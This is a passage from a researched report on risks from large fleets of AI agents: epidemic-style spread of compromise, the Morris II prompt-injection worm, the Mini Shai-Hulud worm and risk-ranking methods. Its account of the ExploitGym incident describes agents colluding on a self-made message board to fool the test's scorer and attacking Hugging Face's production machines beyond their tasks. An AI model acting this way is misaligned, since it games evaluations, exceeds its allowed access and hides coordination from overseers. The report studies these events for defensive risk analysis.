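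The same false commentary misled two Claude models and a Gemini model, each in its own market. With neutral commentary, every order these agents placed moved the price towards the true value. With the false commentary, the share of orders in the right direction fell to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A firm that ran Claude and Gemini side by side would have had little protection from a planted story that both read. However, the agents had no other source to check the commentary against, and a real market has many assets and traders who would profit from correcting the price.

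### When does a compromise keep spreading?

A compromise that passes between agents behaves somewhat like an infectious disease. Epidemiologists have long had a simple way to tell whether an outbreak will die out, and *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) applies it to fleets of AI agents. Nagaraj and Lee both work in the US Federal Reserve System, but the views in the paper are their own.

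Their model starts with one compromised agent. Each agent has contact with a certain number of others, and each contact has the same chance of passing the compromise on. Multiplying the two gives the branching ratio, β, which is roughly the number of further agents that each compromised agent will compromise:

β = average contacts per agent × chance of transmission per contact

If β is 0.8, the first agent compromises 0.8 others on average, those compromise 0.64 more, and so on. The series 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … adds up to 5, so the average outbreak stops at about five agents whether the fleet has a thousand or a million. If β is above 1, each round is larger than the last until uncompromised agents start to run out.

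To find where it stops, let S be the share of the fleet that a large outbreak eventually reaches. An agent has, on average, β contacts along which the compromise would pass, and a share S of them end up compromised. The number that could infect it therefore averages βS. In a large fleet with random contacts, the chance that this number is zero is e^(−βS), and the agents with none are the ones that escape. They make up 1 − S of the fleet, so:

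S = 1 − e^(−βS)

For β = 1.5, the solution is S ≈ 0.58, since 1 − e^(−1.5 × 0.58) is also about 0.58. A large outbreak would therefore reach about 58% of the fleet. The share is 31% at β = 1.2 and 80% at β = 2, so a small increase in β just above the threshold makes a large outbreak much larger. An outbreak can also die out early by chance. At β = 1.5, a compromise that starts in one random agent has a 58% chance of growing into a large outbreak.

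If the fleet is divided into ten equal segments with no contact between them, a compromise that starts in one segment can reach 58% of that segment, or 5.8% of the fleet. Nagaraj and Lee stress that this limit applies to each starting point. An attacker who starts outbreaks in three segments can reach about 17% of the fleet, and one who starts them in all ten can reach 58%, the same as in the undivided fleet. Segmentation is much less effective against an attacker who can send the same email to agents in every segment than against a single accidental infection.

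The 5.8% figure also depends on each agent having as many contacts inside its segment as it used to have in the whole fleet, which would be the case if the company rebuilt its teams of agents inside each segment. If the company only cut the links between segments, each agent would keep about a tenth of its contacts, β would fall to 0.15, and the outbreak would die out.

Whether an attack works on other models affects its chance of spreading from one agent to another. Suppose half of a fleet with β = 1.5 runs one model and half runs another, mixed at random. If the attack works on only one model, half of each agent's contacts are immune, β falls to 0.75, and the outbreak stays small. If it works on both, β stays at 1.5.

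#### Persuasion as a second route

Agents can pass on a compromise without exploiting any software flaw. A compromised agent may send another a request that looks authorised, which the second agent then carries out with its own permissions. Nagaraj and Lee treat this kind of persuasion as a second network, with its own contacts and chance of success, and add its branching ratio to that of the technical route. If the technical route has a ratio of 0.8 and persuasion 0.4, the total is 1.2. Someone who checked only the technical links would expect a handful of compromised agents, but an outbreak could reach 31% of the fleet.

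Adding the two ratios is correct only if a persuaded agent becomes as infectious as a hacked one. If it can pass on the request but not the technical compromise, the larger ratio determines whether the outbreak continues. That ratio is 0.8, so the outbreak dies out. Nagaraj and Lee think persuaded agents are more likely to be as infectious as hacked ones where agents write to a workspace that other agents read.

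Using a mix of models may also be less effective against persuasion than against software exploits. An exploit depends on details that differ between products, while a convincing request depends on the task, which may be the same for every agent. Nagaraj and Lee raise this as a possibility that still needs to be tested by experiment. If persuasion alone had a branching ratio of 1.5, it could reach at least 58% of the fleet, no matter how many segments the technical network had.

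Nagaraj and Lee checked their formulas by simulating fleets of 4,000 agents, and the results differed from the predicted shares by about half a percentage point on average. The simulation uses the same assumptions as the formulas, so it confirms the algebra but doesn't show that real fleets behave this way. Their numbers are illustrative, and they call measuring the real ones the central open problem. Real contacts are also unlikely to be random. If most agents talk to no other agents but all of them read one shared folder, the average number of contacts looks low, yet one altered file could reach every agent.

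### Experiments on agents that influence one another

In 2024 Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi built a laboratory worm called Morris II, a piece of text that led an AI email assistant to copy it into outgoing messages, where the recipients' assistants could pick it up and do the same. The experiment showed that a prompt injection could spread from one assistant to another. It couldn't measure the branching ratio in a real fleet (the average number of assistants that each compromised one goes on to compromise), which depends on how often assistants write to one another and what filters are between them.

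Later experiments provide more evidence on the chance of transmission. In the *CARI* experiment, the malicious service compromised at least 85% of its agents on average, whichever model they ran on. The attack did not pass between agents, but if a compromised agent could attack others at the same success rate, fewer than 1.2 contacts per agent would be enough to push β above 1.

In a 2025 experiment by Hansen and Lee, which Nagaraj and Lee discuss, however, language models were harder to sway than finance professionals had been in an earlier run of the same herding test. Each trader in turn sees a private clue about an asset and the earlier traders' decisions, and can follow either. The models followed their own clue 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. The models followed others more readily when instructed to maximise profit. Swapping the colours that marked good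 and bad news, with the stated probabilities unchanged, also made about a quarter of their decisions plainly wrong. No one in the experiment was trying to deceive the models, and a message written to persuade might sway them more than seeing other traders' choices did.

### Mini Shai-Hulud, May 2026

The clearest recent case of spread between organisations began on 11 May 2026, when attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. The malware was a worm, a program that copies itself from victim to victim. It stole passwords and keys from the computers that installed it. If it found a maintainer's credentials for publishing packages, it looked up the maintainer's other packages and published infected versions of them. According to The Hacker News, the worm reached more than 170 packages on npm and PyPI, including some from the AI companies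 Mistral AI and Guardrails AI.

The worm fits the branching model if we count publishing accounts rather than packages, since one account may control dozens of packages. Suppose 1,000 computers install an infected release from each compromised account, and one in 500 holds credentials the worm can use. Each compromised account then leads to two more, so β is 2, even though the worm spreads no further from 99.8% of the computers. The real β is unknown because nobody has published a record of which account infected which. Dividing 170 packages by the first 42 would not give it, because those 42 all came from one intrusion.

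Press reports also cited 518 million downloads, but this is an all-time total, mostly of clean versions. At least 400 online repositories held stolen credentials, which is better evidence of actual harm but still not a count of victims.

The malicious TanStack packages carried valid attestations, which are signed records that npm can attach to a package showing the source code and build system it came from. The attackers had run their own code inside TanStack's release process, so the records were accurate and the signatures genuine. A researcher at StepSecurity said this was the first documented npm worm to produce validly attested packages, and that the attestations met Build Level 3 of SLSA, a widely used standard for secure software building.

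*Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), published by SLSA, the organisation behind the standard, disputes the second claim. Level 3 requires a build system to keep jobs from interfering with one another, and TanStack's did not. The attackers planted code through one job, and the release job later picked it up from a shared store. npm's built-in attestations reach only Level 2. According to SLSA, a Level 3 system would have blocked this route but would not have fixed the faulty setting that first let the attackers in.

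If a user had checked before installing that the package came from the expected project and build system, the check would have passed at either level. However, both release jobs that published the malicious versions had ended in failure, which was a warning sign. In SLSA's view, an alert for packages published by failed jobs would have caught the attack within minutes, but standard tools do not check for this.

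On some computers, the worm also installed a program that deleted the owner's files if the owner cancelled a particular access token, which is usually one of the first things a victim would do. It changed the settings of AI coding assistants, including Claude Code, so that it would run again whenever a developer opened one. SC Media reports that OpenAI found two employees' devices compromised, and that a later wave of similar malware put backdoors into 32 Red Hat packages.

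Mini Shai-Hulud shows that a compromise can spread quickly between organisations whose only link is the software they install. However, it spread through developers' computers and accounts, and did not require manipulating an AI model.

### The Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026

In the other large case, AI agents spread the attack, and no outside attacker started it. On 8 July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI systems can exploit software flaws. The agents ran on several OpenAI models, and each was supposed to work alone. By 13 July about 1,200 of them had communicated with one another, and about 700 had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026),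 who spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

The test's designers had unintentionally given some of the agents impossible tasks. Many of these agents started looking for a way to cheat. They could all install software from the same internal repository, where users could see one another's activity, so they noticed that other agents were running at the same time. One agent used the repository to set up a message board. Within a few hours more than 50 agents had found it, and by the end they had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

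Most of the discussion was about how to fool the program that scored the test. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July as part of this effort, and the investigators think its main purpose was to learn how the scoring worked. Agents joined it even though they recognised in their written reasoning that it was outside their tasks. SC Media reports that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and accessed private repositories and credentials.

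The 700 agents that joined the attack were 58% of the 1,200 that had found the message board. The branching model also gives 58% for β = 1.5, but this is a coincidence, because the model's figure is a share of the whole fleet. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, at most 3.5% of them joined the attack. The 58% also understates how readily agents joined once they were on the board, because the 1,200 include agents that had left before the attack began. Of the agents using the board on the afternoon of 11 July, the great majority took part.

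It is also hard to tell how much of this behaviour spread from one agent to another. The agents had similar models, the same kind of task and the same reason to cheat, so many of them might have misbehaved in similar ways without any contact, which would make this partly a common-cause failure. But there is good evidence that they influenced one another. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to others, which often passed parts of them on. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to the coordinator. To separate the two effects, someone would have to give the same impossible tasks to agents that cannot communicate, and compare how many turn to attacks of this kind.

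The records leave some room for error. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts, and they describe these agents as often unreliable. The data lacked a small part of the communication from the agents being studied. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say they note any omission important to their conclusions.

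The case is closest to Nagaraj and Lee's second route, in which an agent acts because another has asked it to. Anyone calculating β for this fleet beforehand would have got zero, because the design gave the agents no contact with one another. They came into contact through the package repository, so a list of links between agents also has to include every shared service where one agent can leave something that another can read.

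## How does scale change the risk calculation?

Security teams rarely have time to deal with every threat they list, so they rank them, usually by multiplying each threat's likelihood by its impact. The FAIR Institute's *How Expected Loss Can Be a Misleading Estimate of Risk* criticises this method because teams often multiply labels such as "high" and "medium" instead of numbers. Even with good numbers, the result is only an average, the expected loss, which hides the range of possible losses. For a threat to a shared component, that range can matter far more than the average.

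### Two risks with the same average

Suppose an assistant has one million users, and each has a 0.1% chance of coming to harm in a given year. The expected number of victims is 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000 a year.

If thieves break into accounts one at a time, and each of a million users has a 0.1% chance of being a victim in a given year, the yearly total will stay close to 1,000, provided one theft doesn't affect the chance of another. The standard deviation is √(1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.999), or about 32, so in 19 years out of 20 the number of victims will be between roughly 940 and 1,060.

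Now suppose all the harm would come from one attack on the system prompt, which has a 0.1% chance of happening in any year and would harm all one million users. Each user's annual risk is still 0.1%, and the expected number of victims is still 1,000 a year. But on average, 999 years out of 1,000 would have no victims, and the remaining year would have a million.

Past records would make the shared attack look like the smaller risk. Over ten years the thieves would harm about 10,000 people, while a service exposed only to the shared attack would have a 99% chance of recording no victims.

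Separate thefts and a shared attack can both average 1,000 victims a year but differ greatly in expected shortfall, the average loss in a given share of the worst cases. For separate thefts, the yearly total roughly follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 31.6. The worst 1% of years average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, which gives 1,000 + 2.67 × 31.6 ≈ 1,084 victims. The shared attack hits a million victims in one year out of a typical 1,000. The worst 1% is then ten years, one with a million victims and nine with none, so the average is 1,000,000 ÷ 10 = 100,000 victims.

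| Victims per year | Separate thefts | One shared attack |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Standard deviation | 32 | 31,607 |
| Level that at most 1% of years exceed | 1,074 | 0 |
| Average of the worst 1% of years | 1,084 | 100,000 |
| Average of the worst 0.1% of years | 1,106 | 1,000,000 |

The third row shows a weakness of targets based on percentiles. The shared attack happens in fewer than 1% of years, so a company that promised few victims in 99% of years could keep that promise by moving all its risk into one rare disaster.

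Real services face both separate thefts and shared attacks, and even a small share of risk from shared attacks is enough to cause most of the harm in the worst years. If nine-tenths of each user's risk came from separate thefts and one-tenth from the shared attack, the worst 1% of years would still average about 11,000 victims.

Expected shortfall can also fail to reflect a reduction in the size of the largest disasters. Suppose the provider splits the million users into ten segments, and an attacker has to break into each one separately, with a 0.1% chance of success per segment per year. The largest likely event now has 100,000 victims instead of a million. Yet the average of the worst 1% of years is still exactly 100,000, because the smaller disasters happen about ten times as often. The improvement appears only further into the tail, where the average of the worst 0.1% of years falls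 from 1,000,000 to about 104,500.

Any single figure for risk loses some information. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) proposes describing a risk as a "set of triplets", each containing a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. Paté-Cornell (2025) similarly describes risk by the whole probability distribution of outcomes. For a shared component, this means keeping the number of people affected separate from the likelihood, at least until someone has looked at both.

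### Why a larger fleet does not average out a shared shock

Nagaraj and Lee prove a general version of this result. In their model, the harm to each agent has two parts. One comes from a shared shock, such as a bad model update, which has probability p and does an average of M units of harm per agent. The other part is independent from agent to agent and averages μ. Let τ be the tail level, so that τ = 0.99 means the worst 1% of cases. As the fleet grows, the expected shortfall of the average harm per agent approaches:

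M·p/(1 − τ) + μ

The independent harms average out, just as the share of heads settles near one half over many coin tosses. The shock hits all the agents together, so adding agents does not dilute it. If the shock is rare enough to fall entirely within the worst cases, it makes up a share p/(1 − τ) of them, and multiplying that share by M gives the tail charge. For the shared attack on the million users, M is 1, p is 0.001, μ is 0 and 1 − τ is 0.01. The tail charge is therefore 0.001 ÷ 0.01 = 0.1, a tenth of the fleet, or 100,000 people.

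In the same example, with separate thefts, losses in the worst 1% of years are about 27% above average for 100,000 users, 8% above for a million, and less than 1% above for 100 million. With the shared attack, losses in those years are 100 times the average at every size.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The shock either happens or doesn't, and its average harm per agent settles at a fixed amount as the fleet grows.
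- The other harms are independent of one another and of the shock. They follow the same distribution, and their variance is finite.
- The shock's probability p is no greater than 1 − τ. If it is greater, the shock fills the whole tail and the formula becomes M + μ.
- All the harm can be added up on one scale.
- Agents do not react to one another.

Nagaraj and Lee later drop the last assumption. If each agent adds to its own harm a fraction λ of the average harm among the others, the result above grows by a factor of 1/(1 − λ), which is 2.5 when λ is 0.6. They also show that agents can create a tail risk without any shared component if they follow one another more closely in bad conditions than in good ones. Nagaraj and Lee assume this behaviour, and whether real agents show it is an open question.

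The paper is preliminary and its numbers are again illustrative, but the theorem is better supported because it adapts a well-established result about loan portfolios, where the shared shock is a recession. It is hard to know what values of M and p to use.

Examining agents one at a time will not reveal the problem. In the example, each user has the same 0.1% risk whether the harm is shared or not. What differs is the correlation between one user's harm and another's, written ρ below. For N users who each have a variance of σ², and the same correlation between every pair:

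variance of the total = N × σ² × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

With a million users, even a correlation of 0.001 raises the standard deviation from 32 to 1,000, and a study of a few hundred users would be very unlikely to detect a correlation that small. *Liquidity-Based Audit of Algorithmic Trading Strategies* (2026) makes a similar point about trading programs. Programs that each pass an audit of their own decisions can still be fragile together because their strategies respond to the same market shocks.

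### When attackers choose their targets

The usual score can also rank threats in the wrong order when they are deliberate, because it estimates likelihood and impact separately. A system with many users attracts attackers, so the likelihood of an attack depends on its impact.

Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, examined the formula's use in scoring terrorist threats to US infrastructure. The formula leaves out correlations between its terms, which can reverse its rankings. For example, two tax assistants might each have 10,000 users in the six busy months of the year and 100 in the other six, an average of 5,050. One faces a 6% chance of attack every month. The other faces a 10% chance in busy months and none in quiet ones, an average of 5%, because its attackers wait until it has many users. Multiplying the averages gives 303 expected victims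 a month for the first assistant and about 253 for the second. The true figure for the second is 500, because its attacks come only when it has 10,000 users.

How much a system's reach attracts attackers depends on their costs. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, a paper on the economics of cybercrime, distinguishes attacks that cost about the same however many people they hit from attacks that take effort for each victim. Attackers who must put effort into each victim have to pick unusually valuable ones and ignore almost everyone else, which helps explain why most careless internet users come to no harm. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of guessing security questions. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than it earned.

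A shared component removes much of this protection. An attacker may spend months getting into one provider, but only has to do it once to reach people who would never have been worth attacking individually. Separate attacks may also be starting to take less effort per person. Nagaraj and Lee expect AI agents to make it much easier to research victims and tailor attacks to them, though they admit that the evidence is still preliminary.

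A small calculation shows where the shared component becomes the better target. Suppose breaking into a provider costs an attacker $2 million, and the expected cost of getting caught is another $1 million. The attack brings in $5 per user on average, after allowing for the chance that it fails. The attacker's alternative is to rob a single small company for a profit of $50,000. The provider is the better target once it has more than:

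($3,000,000 + $50,000) ÷ $5 = 610,000 users

An attacker would lose $2.5 million if the provider had 100,000 users but make $47 million if it had ten million. If better security raised the cost of the break-in from $2 million to $4 million, the break-even point would move to 1,010,000 users.

This threshold is a simplified version of one that Nagaraj and Lee derive. It assumes that the attacker's costs stay the same as the service grows. That may be wrong, since large providers can afford better security and attract more police attention. If each additional user added more than $5 to the attacker's costs, growth would make the provider a less attractive target. The threshold also assumes that the attacker wants money. An attacker with a government's budget who mainly wants to cause disruption may attack a service well below the profitable size.

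In another part of Nagaraj and Lee's model, the probability of attack rises in proportion to the number of users until an attack is certain. In the earlier example, doubling the users from one million to two million would double the yearly probability from 0.1% to 0.2%. The expected number of victims would rise from 1,000 to 4,000, and the average number in the worst 1% of years would rise from 100,000 to 400,000. The exact proportion follows from a cost curve they chose for convenience, but expected harm grows faster than the number of users as long as a larger service is more likely to be attacked.

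There is good evidence that some attackers weigh costs this way. In *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) reasoned that because developing a new attack has a large fixed cost, mass attackers should keep using an old one until it stops being profitable. They tested this on two million attack records collected by the security firm Symantec. As they predicted, mass attackers mostly used one weakness per version of a program, preferred weaknesses that were easy to exploit, and were slow to adopt new ones. Earlier work they cite found that web attackers used about 100 of the 50,000 weaknesses then on record.

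This is a reason not to assume that attackers will exploit every weakness in a shared component. However, the records cover attacks on large numbers of separate computers, using methods that many criminals share, so they are weaker evidence about the specialised groups most able to break into an AI provider. Allodi and colleagues treat attacks by those groups as a separate and much rarer kind.

Their model also suggests that sharing a component can discourage attackers, because a provider can fix it for everybody at once, leaving attackers less time to recover the cost of the attack. When people have to update their own computers, more than six months may pass before 90% of those computers are safe, and the attacker can earn money throughout. A quick fix is little help against an attack that pays within hours, such as copying customer records with stolen tokens.

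Attackers also respond to defences. Cox, quoted in SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*, recommends that defenders work out the attacker's best response to each possible defence before choosing between them. Nagaraj and Lee give an example in which spending more on detection pushes attackers towards routes that the monitoring doesn't cover. Scoring each route separately would record the improvement on the monitored route but miss the increased risk elsewhere.

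### What if nobody can estimate the probability?

All these calculations used a yearly probability of 0.1%, and a critic could fairly question the source of that figure. Large deliberate attacks on AI providers are too rare for past counts to give a reliable probability. Even after ten years without one, the yearly probability could be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. Attackers also learn and change their methods, so a past rate may not hold next year. Experts have a poor record of predicting conflicts and other events that depend on an opponent's decisions. The US Food and Drug Administration won't accept probabilities based on past incidents when it reviews the security of medical devices.

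Nagaraj and Lee add a reason why collecting more incident data might not help. Most recorded attacks come from criminals looking for easy money, who tend to avoid the best-defended targets. The largest disasters are more likely to come from attackers who care less about cost. Even a very long record, if it consists mostly of attacks by the first group, could be a poor guide to the second.

The objection is right that nobody should present 0.1%, or the 100,000 victims that follow from it, as a measurement of a real service. But several useful comparisons do not need an exact probability.

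One way to assess a shared attack is to ask how unlikely it would have to be not to matter. Suppose a provider's records show that account thefts harm about 1,000 people a year, and an average of 1,084 in the worst 1% of years. A shared attack that would harm all one million users adds at least as much to that worst-year average as the thefts do, unless its yearly probability is below about one in 92,000. The provider would struggle to justify that much confidence in a system that any of several employees can change.

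Engineers can compare designs in the same way. If splitting a service into ten separate segments cuts the number of people one break-in can reach from a million to 100,000, the split reduces the expected number of victims unless it makes break-ins at least ten times as frequent. An engineer may be able to judge that without knowing how frequent break-ins are now. The comparison requires the segments to be separate, because one password that opens all ten would again expose all million people to a single break-in.

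The number of users affected is not enough to rank every threat, because the worst case for many shared components is "all users". It helps to also record what an attacker would need, such as one employee's password, the cooperation of two employees, or control of a signing key that never leaves a secure machine. These requirements do not give a probability, but they let a team judge whether one route is harder than another.

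A stress test goes further by assuming that the attack has succeeded and working out what follows. Nagaraj and Lee propose comparing the harm that agents could do in a crisis with the harm that staff and automatic controls could prevent or reverse. If their illustrative figures are put in terms of refunds, a fleet of agents might issue up to 3,000 wrong refunds an hour on an ordinary day, while the company could stop or reverse 15,000. During an attack, the agents might issue 22,000 an hour and the overloaded staff could deal with only 6,000, leaving 16,000 that nobody catches. The company would have passed a test based on ordinary days. It can find most of the figures for the stress test by looking at the agents' permissions and running drills.

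This kind of subtraction works only for harm that someone can undo. For irreversible harm, such as the deletion of the only copy of a database, Nagaraj and Lee instead require the probability to stay below a fixed limit. The unknown probability therefore comes back for some of the most serious harms, and the best a company may be able to do is find out which side of a threshold it is on. Suppose a second person's approval for every prompt change would cost $200,000 a year and stop half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, each of which would cost $400 million. On average, the approval step pays for itself if the yearly probability of a successful attack is above:

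$200,000 ÷ (0.5 × $400,000,000) = 0.1%

Two colleagues who put the probability at 1% and 5% cannot settle their disagreement from the records, but both would pay for the second approval.

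## Does it matter how harm is spread among people?

Suppose three attacks on an AI service each cost its users $1 million in total. In the first, one person loses the whole million. In the second, a million people lose a dollar each. In the third, a thousand people who cannot afford it lose $1,000 each. A threat model that records only the total loss gives all three the same score.

The total leaves out how many people lost something, how much each of them lost, and how badly it hurt them. Economists often estimate the hurt with the logarithm of a person's wealth, which makes losing half of one's money equally bad for rich and poor:

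harm to one person = ln(wealth before ÷ wealth after)

The wealth figures below are invented.

| Attack | Wealth before | Loss per person | Harm per person | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One victim | $10,000,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.105 | 0.1 |
| A million victims | $50,000 | $1 | 0.00002 | 20 |
| A thousand victims | $2,000 | $1,000 | 0.693 | 693 |

On these figures the third attack does about 35 times as much harm as the second. But if the single victim had owned just over $1 million and ended up with one dollar, the harm by this method would be 13.8, less than the 20 for the million people who each lost a dollar. Many people would say that ruining someone is worse. Threat modellers don't have to settle this if they separately record the number of victims, the loss per person and the victims' ability to bear it.

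### Individual risk and societal risk

Regulators of hazardous industries have long distinguished individual risk, the chance that a given person comes to harm in a year, from societal risk, the chance that a single event harms at least a given number of people.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) uses a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for an individual member of the public's risk of death, and regards 1 in a million as very low. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) also shows how an average can mislead. In the late 1990s, gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year in Britain, which is below even the 1 in a million level. But some landlords were skipping safety checks on heaters, so their tenants, many of them young, faced a greater risk than the average.

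The Dutch rules avoid this by using the risk to an imaginary person who stands unprotected at one spot all year. The decree *Besluit externe veiligheid inrichtingen* (Staatsblad, 2004) limits that person's risk of death to one in a million a year at a home, school or hospital near a new hazardous site. An AI provider could likewise calculate the risk to a user who has connected their mail, files and payment account, instead of averaging it with the risk to millions who only ask for recipes.

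Each of the million users in the earlier example had a 0.1% risk from either the separate thefts or the shared attack, so individual risk doesn't distinguish the two cases. An F–N curve does, by plotting F(N), the yearly frequency of events that harm at least N people, against N. For the thefts, F(1) is 1,000 and F(2) is zero, since each theft has one victim. For the shared attack, F(N) is 0.001 for every N from one to a million. Adding up F(N) over all values of N gives the area under the curve, which is the expected number of victims a year and equals 1,000 in both cases. The curve's shape shows whether the victims are harmed one at a time or all together.

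To draw the curve for an AI service, an analyst has to decide what counts as one event. If an attacker sends the same malicious email to fifty thousand mailboxes over a month, that could be one event with fifty thousand victims or fifty thousand events with one victim each. It seems better to count everything one attacker does with one flaw as a single event, because a single fix would have stopped it all.

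### How the British and the Dutch draw the line

HSE considers the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from a group of industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk to be just tolerable after improvements. HSE set no figures for other numbers of deaths, but its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, extended the limit to them by assuming that an accident with ten times as many deaths should be ten times rarer.

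The Dutch guideline for fixed sites such as chemical plants is steeper:

F(N) = 10⁻³ ÷ N² per year

For N = 10, this gives 10⁻³ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁵, or one in 100,000 a year. For N = 100, it gives 10⁻³ ÷ 10,000 = 10⁻⁷, or one in 10 million a year. When the number of deaths rises tenfold, the allowed frequency falls a hundredfold. The guideline for transport routes in Staatsblad (2013) has the same slope but allows ten times the frequency at each number of deaths.

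| Deaths in one accident | British line, per year | Dutch guideline for fixed sites, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |

The British and Dutch lines differ less in practice than they do in the table. The British line marks the point where a risk becomes intolerable, and HSE expects companies to reduce risk well below it where they reasonably can. Dutch local authorities had to compare a site's societal risk with the Dutch line and explain their decision, but they could accept a higher risk because the line was never a legal limit.

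Because its slope is steeper, the Dutch guideline gives more weight to a death in a large accident than to one in a small accident, while the British limit weights them equally. If every accident at a site kills exactly N people, the British limit allows N × 0.01/N = 0.01 expected deaths a year, whatever N is. The Dutch guideline allows N × 0.001/N² = 0.001/N, which is 0.0001 expected deaths a year if each accident kills ten people and 0.00001 if each kills a hundred.

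The Netherlands has since moved away from this approach. An evaluation found that F–N curves did not match how officials and citizens think about such risks, according to *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a note by Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving, a network of Dutch safety specialists. Post's *Modernisering omgevingsveiligheid* (2023) gives 1 January 2024 as the date when new rules replaced the curve with mapped zones where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could kill people.

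### Is one event with a hundred victims worse than a hundred events with one?

Economists use "catastrophe aversion" to mean a preference for spreading the same expected number of deaths over smaller events. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) reviews the arguments and the evidence on whether people have this preference.

A one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths has the same expected toll as 200 certain deaths. But the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that losing 200 million people, about two-thirds of the US population when he wrote, would be far more than a million times as bad as losing 200. A country might not be able to feed or govern the survivors. However, each victim loses just as much however many others die, and a government that spends more on preventing large accidents than small ones may save fewer people overall.

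Deaths can even do less harm when they happen together. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four choosing among four aircraft, one of which has a fatal defect. Whether they travel together or separately, each has a one-in-four chance of dying. But if they travel together and die, hardly anyone is left to grieve.

Surveys mostly find that people are not averse to catastrophes. Of the 19 results that Rheinberger and Treich tabulate, 13 point to a preference for the more catastrophic option, three point to aversion, and three are mixed. When researchers asked 222 people about the London Underground, 67% thought that 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in a single accident, and 20% thought the opposite.

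I would not read this as a verdict, and neither do the reviewers, who stress that the choices were hypothetical.

 

People's answers also depend on how the question is worded. In a well-known experiment, 72% of people chose a certain outcome over a gamble when the question described the outcomes as lives saved, but 78% chose the gamble when the same outcomes were described as deaths. People may also be unable to feel the difference between a hundred deaths and a thousand, which would make their answers a poor guide to policy.

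British regulators have not settled whether to give large accidents extra weight. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes legal guidance that decisions about safety spending should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go". Guidance for chemical sites, now withdrawn, preferred the unweighted expected number of deaths because research had questioned the extra weight.

For an AI service, analysts can resolve much of the dispute by estimating the knock-on harm directly. A support team might restore one stolen account in an hour, but if attackers take 100,000 accounts on the same day, some owners will wait for weeks. The estimated loss should include the extra harm each victim suffers because there are so many others, and adding a further penalty for the size of the event would count that harm twice. But some shared losses are easier to put right, because a provider that finds one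 fraudulent change can refund everyone it affected.

### When fairness and catastrophe aversion conflict

Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, showed that catastrophe aversion conflicts with a preference for equal individual risks. A case with two people is enough to see why. Let p and q be their chances of dying, independent of each other, and let u(0), u(1) and u(2) be the value that a decision-maker puts on no deaths, one death and two deaths. The expected value is:

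(1 − p)(1 − q) × u(0) + (p + q − 2pq) × u(1) + pq × u(2)

which rearranges to:

u(0) − (p + q) × [u(0) − u(1)] + pq × [u(0) − 2u(1) + u(2)]

If the sum of the two risks is fixed, only the last term can change, and pq is largest when the risks are equal. So for someone who prefers equal risks, the last bracket must be positive. This means they prefer an even chance of no deaths or two deaths to one certain death, which is the opposite of catastrophe aversion.

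For example, if one of two people is certain to die and the other is safe, exactly one will die. Giving each an independent 50% risk is fairer, but it creates a 25% chance that both die.

People disagree about which of the two to give up. In *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, Hammerton and colleagues (1982) asked whether it was better for one unidentified person in a group of 100 to die for certain or for each of the 100 to face an independent 1% risk of death. Rheinberger and Treich report that 100 of the 118 people surveyed accepted the certain death. In a later replication, 42 of 53 preferred the independent risks.

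In *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2018) consider Keeney's result of limited relevance to real catastrophes because it depends on the risks being independent. If one coin toss decides which of two people dies, each has a 50% risk and exactly one dies. If the toss instead decides whether both die or neither does, each still has a 50% risk, so the risk is shared just as fairly, but there is now a 50% chance of two deaths.

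Dividing a service into segments works the same way. In the earlier example, it made the largest likely event smaller without changing any user's risk, so Keeney's conflict is not a reason to avoid segmentation.

Testing changes on a small group of users first can be unfair. If a provider always uses the same 1% of users, they bear the harm from every fault that the test catches. Picking a new 1% at random each time gives everyone the same risk over the year without exposing more people to any one fault. However, the users who happen to be in the group when a fault occurs still suffer the whole loss. *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (Keeney and Winkler, 1985) distinguishes fairness in the risks people face beforehand from fairness in the outcome. Random selection makes the risks fair, but the provider would have to compensate the users who were harmed to make the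 outcome fairer.

### When every service fails the same people

An F–N curve is based on the number of people harmed in each event, so it doesn't show whether the same people are harmed repeatedly, which can happen when many companies build on one model.

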